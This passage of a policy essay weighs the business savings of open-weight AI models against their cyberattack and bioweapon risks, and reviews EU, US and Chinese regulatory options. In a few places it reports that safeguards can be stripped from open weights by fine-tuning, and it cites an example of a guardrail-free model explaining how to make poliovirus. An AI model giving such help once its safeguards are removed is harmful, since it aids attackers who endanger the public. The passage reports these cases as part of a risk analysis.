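In its December update, AISI said the lag had "broadly held" while openly available models had become more capable. Faisal notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Claude Mythos 5, the closed model it matched. Moonshot published the weights a few weeks later, so anyone who wanted a private copy waited about five months. The December comparison used three new networks and no short tasks, so it can't show whether the lag has changed by a month or two since July.

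Even if open-weight models stay a fixed time behind closed ones, the abilities that a download gives attackers can vary widely. Before April 2026 no model, open or closed, could finish The Last Ones, so a download could not have given attackers that ability even with no lag. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. In July AISI wasn't sure that open-weight models would repeat those jumps. K3.1 Pro's results show that at least one has come close enough to match a model from June.

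The lag also means something different when the closed model was never on general sale. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from the public, so an ordinary criminal could not have rented it in June. OpenAI was selling the stronger GPT-6 Astra by November, but with safeguards that were off in AISI's tests. For someone who couldn't get past those safeguards, K3.1 Pro may have been the first model of its strength they could use for an attack.

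### What defenders can do before the next release

Martin reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's closed frontier models in 2027. This forecast fits AISI's measurements. A lag of four to seven months from November 2026 would end between March and June 2027, and even the longest lag measured in 2025 would end in September 2027. Those closed models include GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into a network that had no planted weakness.

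The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December. According to the summary in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advises organisations to disconnect anything that doesn't need the internet and patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)". It also advises them to remove old systems that nobody can patch or monitor, use stronger login methods, keep tested backups and practise responding to an attack. The NCSC warns that a risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

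A small company can do much of this in five months. It can turn on automatic updates, remove a forgotten server, require two-factor authentication and check that its backups work. It can take these steps without knowing which flaw an attacker will use.

A hospital scanner or a factory controller may run software whose maker no longer issues patches, and replacing it can take years. "We can't patch everything," Paul Chichester of the NCSC says in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. He expects network design to matter more. An organisation can keep using a vulnerable machine if it separates that machine from the internet and from most of its other computers.

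A company that patches a flaw within hours of its publication can still be too late. Pesoli and colleagues cite figures from the security firm VulnCheck on 884 flaws that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2025. Attackers had exploited almost 29% of them, about 256, on or before the day the flaw appeared in the public register. Separated networks and backups would limit the damage in those cases.

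### How cheap models help defenders

Cheap open-weight models also help the people who protect software. In 2025 the NCSC judged that capable open models would probably make it easier to build tools for both defence and attack. Defenders need to read a great deal of code, much of it confidential. A bank that runs a model on its own machines can check its payment system without sharing the source code.

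Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders can't safely depend on a few frontier developers for price, access and the ability to inspect their tools. A closed model may also refuse legitimate security work. K3.1 Pro attempted every task in AISI's tests, which was worrying but would be convenient for a company testing its own network.

Low prices make it practical to check code in bulk. AISI compared the cost of Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on short tasks that both solved every time, which leaves out the difficult ones. At the prices advertised in July, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek 28 cents, so $1,000 would pay for 80 tasks with Opus or about 3,600 with DeepSeek.

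The saving is much smaller once someone has to check the results. Pesoli and colleagues set out the costs of a search for flaws in a model they call "bugonomics". In simplified form:

cost per fixed flaw = (searching + checking reports + preparing fixes + reviewing and releasing them) ÷ number of genuine flaws

They apply it to a search of the Firefox browser's code with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, accepted 22 as genuine security flaws. Someone therefore had to read about five reports for each real flaw. If each report took an expert between half an hour and two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking them all would have cost between $5,600 and $56,000.

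The cost of the Firefox search itself is not public, so Pesoli and colleagues use Anthropic's search with Mythos Preview as a guide. In that search, 1,000 runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Checking findings can therefore cost as much as searching for them, or more.

The next table uses the Firefox numbers and two invented costs from within those ranges, $10,000 for the search and $150 to check each report. It leaves out the cost of fixing the flaws, which would be the same in each case.

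| | Search | Checking | Cost per genuine flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive model, 112 reports | $10,000 | $16,800 | $1,218 |
| Model at a tenth of the price, 112 reports | $1,000 | $16,800 | $809 |
| Model at a tenth of the price, 200 reports | $1,000 | $30,000 | $1,409 |

Cutting the model's price by 90% reduces the total cost by only a third. If the cheaper model raises more false alarms and takes 200 reports to find the same 22 flaws, it costs more overall than the expensive one.

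Frontier models may help most by raising fewer false alarms. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was more clearly better at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. It was also much better at writing exploits, which let it confirm that a suspected flaw was real.

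Epoch AI also mentions a claim by the start-up AISLE that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. That is encouraging for defenders with small budgets, but recognising a flaw is easier than finding it. Pesoli and colleagues note that, in such tests generally, a model directed to the right part of a program no longer has to search the rest.

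### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they fix it. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. Part of that increase may be due to the extra money those companies spent on looking for flaws.

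Some large projects have kept up well. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April. According to Martin, Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Mozilla connected the model to systems it already had for reproducing faults, removing duplicates, testing fixes and releasing them.

Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers. Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI can send these volunteers reports of faults at machine speed, while the time and money available to handle them stay the same. A volunteer may have to work through unfamiliar code, try to reproduce the fault and check which versions it affects, often at night or at weekends. Even a false report can take hours. Cheaper models will make this worse if their users send in reports without tests or proposed fixes.

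Once a patch is published, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then look for companies that haven't updated. In a report launched in May 2025, the NCSC said the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already fallen to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. More patches therefore make software safer for companies that install them quickly, but also give attackers more information they can use against companies that don't.

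Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would have the best tools and would invest in using them. The first assumption has held up fairly well for large technology companies, but the second looks doubtful for small ones. The company with 60 staff is unlikely to search anyone's source code for flaws. It benefits mainly when its suppliers find flaws and it installs their patches, so it may most need cheap AI to help keep its own machines up to date.

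### Why the lag helps less with biological weapons

Defenders have an unusual advantage in software. A developer that has written a patch can send copies to millions of machines in a day at almost no cost. A company can also disconnect a damaged network and restore its files from a backup.

Defence against a new disease is much slower. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, which was exceptionally fast. Manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses, and health workers had to inject people one at a time. A warning of four to seven months would help a company prepare its network, but it would not be enough to prepare a population for an unknown pathogen, and the deaths could not be reversed.

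AISI's estimate of the lag applies only to hacking, and AISI warns against extending it to other abilities. The baseline is also different for biology. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 that found language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, and that later stages may offer better chances to stop an attacker. For example, companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply dangerous sequences. The two studies tested models far weaker than today's, so they are better support for comparing models with existing tools than for a low estimate of the current risk.

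A moving baseline is especially misleading here because an attacker has to succeed at every stage of a long project. Suppose three stages defeat nearly all amateurs, and each of three models solves a different one. Releasing the first two models would lead to almost no extra attacks, since amateurs would still fail at the remaining stage. Releasing the third would remove the last obstacle, although it gave no more help than either of the others. A reviewer who looked only at attacks after each release would see no warning before the third, and by then nobody could withdraw the first two.

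## Weighing business savings against harm to others, and the rules that could change the balance

Someone who accepts all five premises still has to decide whether the savings are worth the added harm. That is hard to judge partly because those who save money are mostly not the people harmed.

### Who saves, who decides and who gets hurt

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A developer chooses to publish an open-weight model, and a company chooses to use it and keeps the savings on its AI bill. If a criminal later uses the model to help lock a clinic's files, the clinic bears the cost of the attack, though it had no part in either choice.

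Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model is worth $100 million to its developer and $300 million to other businesses, and causes $600 million of expected harm to strangers. Publishing therefore leaves the world $200 million worse off in expectation. The developer publishes anyway because it compares the $100 million only with its own costs, and it would do the same if the harm were $6 billion.

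The developer also ignores the $300 million that goes to other businesses. If publishing would cost the developer $10 million and cause only $50 million of harm, it would withhold the weights, even though releasing them would bring the world a net gain of $240 million. Because the developer's decision doesn't depend on the harm or on other businesses' gains, it could publish too little as well as too much.

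A firm that runs Kimi K3 may also be attacked with it, but that gives the firm no reason to stop using the model, because the attacker would still have a copy.

### Whether a company that adopts the model adds to the risk

Once a model's weights are public, another business using them doesn't change what attackers can do. A company that downloads K3 to review contracts doesn't make K3 better at breaking into networks or easier to get.

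The company can still affect the next release if its money helps pay for it. A rough formula is:

harm added = share of the developer's income × effect of income on the next release × expected harm from that release

Suppose that a company provides 0.1% of a developer's income, that each 1% fall in income makes the next release 0.5% less likely, and that the release would cause $600 million of expected harm. By buying from the developer, the company then adds $300,000 of expected harm. A thousand such customers would together add $300 million, though none of them would notice its own contribution.

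A company that uses K3 through Moonshot's own service or a large licensed host helps pay for the next release, while one that runs K3 itself for its own staff only adds to the model's adoption.

The choice of model matters more. A company that uses a small model creates almost no demand for strong hacking ability, while one that gives long agent jobs to the strongest open-weight model adds to demand for the abilities that worry security agencies. It seems reasonable to ask companies to use the smallest model that does the job and to secure the servers they run it on. Giving up open-weight models altogether would cost them a lot, and would achieve very little unless many companies did it together.

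### Why the saving is partly a transfer

A customer's saving overstates the gain to society, because much of it is money that a closed developer no longer receives.

In a simple case, a closed model costs $6 per job and an open-weight one costs $1, and each job takes $1 of computing on either model. A customer with 100 jobs saves $500 by switching. The closed developer loses $600 in revenue and avoids $100 in costs, so it is $500 worse off. The same work gets done with the same amount of computing.

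The customer then finds 50 more jobs, with an average value of $3.50 each, that were not worth doing at $6. Each now brings an average gain of $2.50, and nobody else loses that money.

| | Customer | Closed developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 existing jobs | +$500 | −$500 | $0 |
| 50 new jobs | +$125 | $0 | +$125 |

Some of the saving on existing jobs can also be a real gain. If the closed model took $2 of computing per job instead of $1, switching would free $100 worth of chips and electricity for other uses. Replacing a large model with a small one often frees computing in this way.

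These gains have to be weighed against the income that closed developers lose, which pays for training, research and the teams that investigate misuse. If they invest less, better models may arrive later. Nobody has a good estimate of how long the delay would be, and people who think AI is advancing too fast would count it as a benefit.

The answer also depends on whose gains one counts. When a German firm stops paying an American developer, almost all of the saving is a gain for Germany, but for the world as a whole it is a transfer from the developer to the firm.

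### The break-even sum

The estimate by Nagle and Yue that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 holds the amount of work fixed, so it counts lower bills and no new jobs. If demand grows in a straight line as the price falls, the gain from new jobs is:

gain from new work = ½ × saving on existing work × growth in use

Doubling use would be worth $12.4 billion, and tripling it $24.8 billion. So $24.8 billion can serve as an upper bound on the net gain in 2025, unless cheaper models would have more than tripled use or saved a great deal of computing.

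Now suppose that publishing open-weight models creates a small yearly chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The chance at which expected harm equals the benefit is:

$24.8 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 2.48% a year

A 2.48% annual chance means one disaster every 40 years on average, or about a 22% chance of at least one in a decade. The 2.48% must include only the risk that publication adds, not the risk of disasters that would have happened anyway. If the true figure is lower and the disaster is the only harm, the savings outweigh the expected harm.

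The result changes in proportion to whatever one puts in.

| Net benefit per year | $100 billion loss | $1 trillion loss | $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| $24.8 billion | 24.8% | 2.48% | 0.25% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 10% | 1% |

The last row allows for the growth of the market since 2025. The break-even chance varies by a factor of 2,000 across the table, and no one can estimate the real chance well enough to say whether it is above or below most of these figures. This calculation is useful mainly for testing claims. Someone can't reasonably oppose publication over the added risk of a trillion-dollar disaster if they put that risk at one in a million per year, or defend publication by pointing to lower AI bills if they put it at 10%.

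A trillion dollars is also small compared with the harm in the worst cases. US agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million when they judge safety rules, so $1 trillion is equivalent to preventing about 77,000 deaths, while Covid-19 killed many millions of people.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation leaves out frequent smaller harms, such as a $50,000 ransom or a fake sexual image of a schoolgirl. It also leaves out most benefits of open weights other than price, such as privacy, help for defenders, and researchers' ability to examine how a model works and repeat one another's experiments.

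Weighing savings against harm also leaves out competition. Xu and colleagues summarise a letter of 24 July 2026 in which a coalition of model developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations argued that open weights help customers avoid dependence on one supplier and keep control of the knowledge they build. Governments that don't want to rely on American companies, or on permission from Washington, have a similar reason to value weights they can hold at home. The monetary value of this independence is hard to estimate, but several governments would clearly pay for it.

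The largest omission in this comparison may be the differences between open-weight models, which need not all be accepted or rejected together. AT&T gets its savings from models such as Gemma, Llama and Nemotron, while most of the worry about hacking is about a few of the strongest models. A rule that treated these groups differently could keep much of the savings and avoid much of the danger.

### Seven instruments compared

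| Instrument | Cost to ordinary business users | Effect on attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | a short delay | none, unless a bad result stops the release |
| Delayed publication | months of hosted access with less price competition | the same months without a private copy |
| Publishing only smaller or filtered models | low for simple tasks, high for long agent jobs | no new strong tools, if every leading developer complies |
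| Duties on hosts | slightly higher prices and identity checks | harder to rent a model, no change on private machines |
| Liability | higher prices, fewer models | indirect, through developers' caution |
| Procurement rules | mostly on firms that sell to governments | indirect, through developers' income |
| Chip controls | fewer and later new models | existing files keep working |

None of the instruments in the table can be used to take a published model away from people who already have it, so each has to be applied before publication or to the computers that run the model.

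### Testing under European law

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the weights under a free and open-source licence and publishes information on the model's architecture and use.

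The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also reduce any serious risks it finds and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A standard approximation shows which models cross the limit:

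training calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so training a model of its design would reach 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens of text, an ordinary amount for a leading developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses 5.1 billion weights per token, would need about 330 trillion tokens. The limit therefore separates large models from small ones quite well. But it measures training computation, and a small model can be more dangerous than its size suggests. For example, DeepSeek's low-priced V4.1 Flash 1017 outscored K3 on a combined index of security tests.

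The licence also affects whether a model is exempt. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Act denies the exemption to open-source models that their makers monetise. K3 probably would not qualify even below the limit, because its licence lets Moonshot charge large hosts. Singapore's framework for generative AI uses a stricter definition of open source, under which a model should come with everything needed to retrain it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that countries and US states disagree on key definitions and on which models their rules should cover.

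These rules cost ordinary business users little. A company that only uses a model has none of these duties. Under guidance that the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that fine-tunes a model normally takes them on only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

The Act doesn't forbid publishing a model above the limit. The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw such a model. European hosts could then no longer offer it, but attackers who already had a copy could keep using it.

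### The American bills

Congress has passed no law of this kind, but members made three serious proposals in late 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version, since revised, required large developers to publish a framework covering catastrophic risks and deployment decisions, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Coverage under that version depended on a developer's revenue, spending and computing. A revenue test works better for identifying closed developers than open ones, because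 a widely downloaded model may earn its maker very little.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the Commerce Secretary stop a release that failed federal standards. Its sponsors include one Republican, Celeste Maloy, who wants "an outside set of eyes" on the companies' work, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

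Most of the SAFE measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, so people could download models that match those worrying Congress today long before the measures took effect. The Commerce Secretary would also get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Those powers would work well on a closed model, because its developer can switch it off, but poorly on an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it.

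Two earlier proposals show how much the politics have moved. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft in September that combined a duty of care for AI firms with a power to block models, but would have overridden state AI laws. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws. Biometric Update covered a bill in October 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing advanced models, including open-source ones, unless they complied with federal oversight.

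The White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models in August 2026 but kept the text secret. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that, according to a leak, the framework doesn't cover open-weight models, and suggests the administration may want more American ones. If the report is right, the framework exempts the models that developers can't monitor or withdraw after release.

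Some people defend that gap by arguing that tests of open models are pointless because users can strip out the safeguards afterwards, but this objection applies only to tests of the model as released. A regulator can have someone remove the safeguards and retrain the model for harm before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and base the decision on that result. A reply to this common argument in Tech Policy Press includes an example from Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though the example doesn't show that the answer would have worked in a laboratory.

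### Delay and smaller models

A developer can offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed a version of this in its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. According to SmarterX, access would begin with a monitored service and widen only when the evidence supported it, up to full release.

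Businesses could use the model in the meantime, but no competing hosts would push the price down. The weights would also lose commercial value during the delay. Usage of models on Vercel's gateway has a half-life of about six weeks. If that pattern held, a model whose weights came out after 24 weeks would have about a sixteenth of its early usage left. Companies that fine-tune a model and keep it for years would lose less from the delay.

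Delaying a model's release gives defenders time to patch software, but it helps much less against diseases, and the delay eventually ends. A policy of publishing only smaller or filtered models can last as long as the developer sticks to it, and it fits the way most companies divide their work. The customers who lose are those, like Harvey, that build on the largest open-weight models.

*Position* (2025) proposes making this approach a legal requirement for leading closed developers. They would have to release small "analog" versions of their large models so that outside researchers could study how the models work. Researchers would get some of the benefits of open weights while the strongest models stayed unpublished, but only to the extent that the small models behave like the large ones.

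### Hosts, liability and public purchasing

Laws could require hosts to check who their customers are, watch for attacks and share information on the accounts they ban. The cost per token would depend on the host's size. Fireworks processes about 40 trillion tokens a day, so a team of investigators that cost $10 million a year would add less than a tenth of a cent per million tokens. For a host with a hundredth of that traffic, the same team would add almost seven cents, more than the cheapest hosts of gpt-oss-120b now charge per million tokens for a typical mix of input and output. A sensible law would let small hosts share a monitoring service, since the cost of running their own would drive them out of the market.

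Such duties would do nothing about models small enough to run privately, or about hosts in countries without the law.

Liability would make developers pay for harm, which is the standard remedy for an externality. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That wording fits an agent that attacks someone without being told to better than a model that follows a criminal's instructions.

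Even under a broader rule, a developer couldn't pay for losses that exceed its worth. Suppose a release carries a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster and the developer is worth $5 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so its expected cost is only $50 million. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers were willing to sell it. Victims would also have to prove which model the attacker used, and investigators often can't tell.

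In Europe, business users may also be liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A company that builds an open model into a product it sells is not exempt and can be liable for defects in it.

Procurement rules are easier to adopt, because a government can decide what it will buy. Most existing ones, such as Australia's ban on DeepSeek's products in federal systems, target a model's country of origin. They protect government data and reduce the developer's income somewhat, but they don't limit what attackers can download, and an American model can be just as useful to a criminal. A government that wanted to reduce misuse could buy only from developers that publish tests of what their models can do after hostile fine-tuning.

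### Export controls and chips

The June 2026 export order on Mythos that Martin describes worked because Anthropic controls every account. No government could have enforced such an order on Kimi K3 after its weights were released. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 that month also gave companies a reason to want a model that nobody can switch off, so strict rules that apply only to closed models may push some companies towards open-weight ones.

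The US government can also restrict the chips that developers need for training. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had used overseas data centres to get round earlier limits on chip imports. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

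That would mean fewer new Chinese models for business users and less pressure on other developers' prices. Attackers would keep K3.1 Pro but might have to wait longer for its successor, which would give defenders more time. The rule slows harmless models as much as dangerous ones, and it has no effect on Mistral or Amazon.

### China's controls on its own models

China has more direct influence over open-weight models than any other country, because its companies make most of the strongest ones. In July, Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to top models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

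On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce followed with a formal proposal, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), to add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. It excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement until the final list takes effect.

Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, that China would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. A ministry spokesperson said the malicious-code technology could endanger national security and humanity if "non-state actors" obtained it. But a company that open-sources restricted AI technology would get an almost automatic licence. The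 controls would cover installing a restricted model on servers abroad, but not foreign customers' use of a Chinese model through an app or a paid online service.

According to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. The registration rule was in force in early November but did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro, a model with serious hacking ability.

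Catherine Thorbecke concludes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models but is showing that it could. In August, Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) had noted that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in the same speech, and that the government had not decided how to balance them. A business that depends on Chinese models can keep the weights it has, but this uncertainty means it can't count on getting the next version.

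### When the law rewards openness

The EU's exemption gives developers a reason to open their models. Qiu and colleagues use game theory to study when such an incentive changes what developers do.

In their model, a developer chooses how open to be on a scale from 0 to 1. A specialist firm then decides how much to improve the model, and the two share the revenue. The regulator sets an openness threshold, θ, and a developer that stays below it pays a penalty, p, which can stand for the cost of the paperwork that open developers avoid. Opening up costs the developer licence income and some work, but it brings a better reputation and moves hosting costs to users. The developer would rather meet the threshold than stay closed when:

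p > θ × [α₀ + (δ − ε − c) × α₁]

Here α₀ is the model's quality at release, α₁ is its quality after the specialist's work, δ is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, ε is the developer's reputation gain from openness, and c is the cost of hosting.

With a threshold of 0.5, an even revenue split (δ = 0.5), ε = 0.15 and c = 0.01, the penalty has to exceed about 0.7 before the developer of a model of quality 1 opens it up, and about 3.4 for a model of quality 5. Better models earn more when closed, so it takes a larger penalty to get their developers to open them.

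Qiu and colleagues find that with a weak model, a well-chosen rule can leave both firms better off, because the specialist improves the model and increases the revenue they share. With a strong model, an effective rule moves money from the developer to the specialist. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, so the rule costs both firms money without increasing openness. If the threshold and penalty are both high, the developer may not release the model at all.

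A fixed reward for openness therefore mostly attracts the makers of weaker models, which are also less dangerous. This makes the EU's exemption slightly less worrying, as does the Act's limit for systemic risk. But Qiu and colleagues treat openness as good in itself and leave out harm to outsiders, as they acknowledge. Their economic model also has a single developer, with no rivals to undercut and no chips or cloud services to sell, so it can't explain why Moonshot publishes a model as strong as K3.1 Pro.

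Requiring developers to make their models fully open can backfire, even apart from the risk of misuse. In Xu and colleagues' theoretical market, a developer sometimes keeps its fee low to win a customer's loyalty. If the law makes the model fully open, the customer can switch to a rival so easily that the low fee is no longer worthwhile, so the developer charges more while it still has the customer. The customer may then do less with the model. The problem can disappear when experience with one model carries over to another.

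### The arguments for open release and for restriction

Business groups argue for open release mainly on grounds of cost and choice. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked US lawmakers to preserve access to these models and said that companies across industries benefit from them. Judging by the sums above, part of this benefit seems to come out of other companies' revenue, but the gain from new work and the value of choice are real.

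In a letter, Microsoft (2026) argues for open-weight models on security grounds. It says that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable abilities, and that many teams can find and fix more flaws than a few can. It also says that closed models can be breached, be misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure. Microsoft sells access to open-weight models, which gives it a financial interest in the argument but doesn't make the argument wrong.

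Supporters of restriction reply that developers can give defenders strong models without releasing them to everyone. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that the risks of publishing some very capable models could outweigh the benefits, and that in such cases developers should share them in other ways, such as through supervised access for researchers. They also called for detailed standards on which parts of a model to release and when.

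Advocates of openness answer that supervised access requires somebody to decide who counts as a defender. A large bank will probably get access, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, or a hospital in a country that Washington distrusts, may not. Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June that access can end quickly. This seems to be the best argument against relying on supervised access. A standard that let qualified defenders apply from any country would only partly address it.

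One country's rules don't bind another's developers, and both sides have to deal with that. If the US government had blocked Amazon's Ergo, attackers would have been no worse off, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on Raschka's combined index, would still have been on Hugging Face. American companies that avoid Chinese models would have lost their best open-weight option.

That argument is strong for a model that trails what is already public, but it weakens as a model approaches the most capable ones. If an American developer published a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, it would give attackers a capability that no downloadable Chinese model yet offers. A national rule could therefore leave models like Ergo alone and apply only to releases clearly more capable than the best model already available to download. This rule would cost ordinary businesses little, but developers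 could still avoid it through a series of small improvements unless the regulator also kept a fixed limit.

A limit on the leading models would eventually need China's agreement. The two governments distrust each other, but neither wants criminals to have better hacking tools, and the Chinese ministry's spokesperson spoke of working with other countries against the spread of dangerous AI. Compliance would be easier to check than with most arms agreements, because a developer can't publish a model in secret. It would be harder to agree on a test for which models are too dangerous to publish, and to persuade France and any other country with a capable developer to use it.
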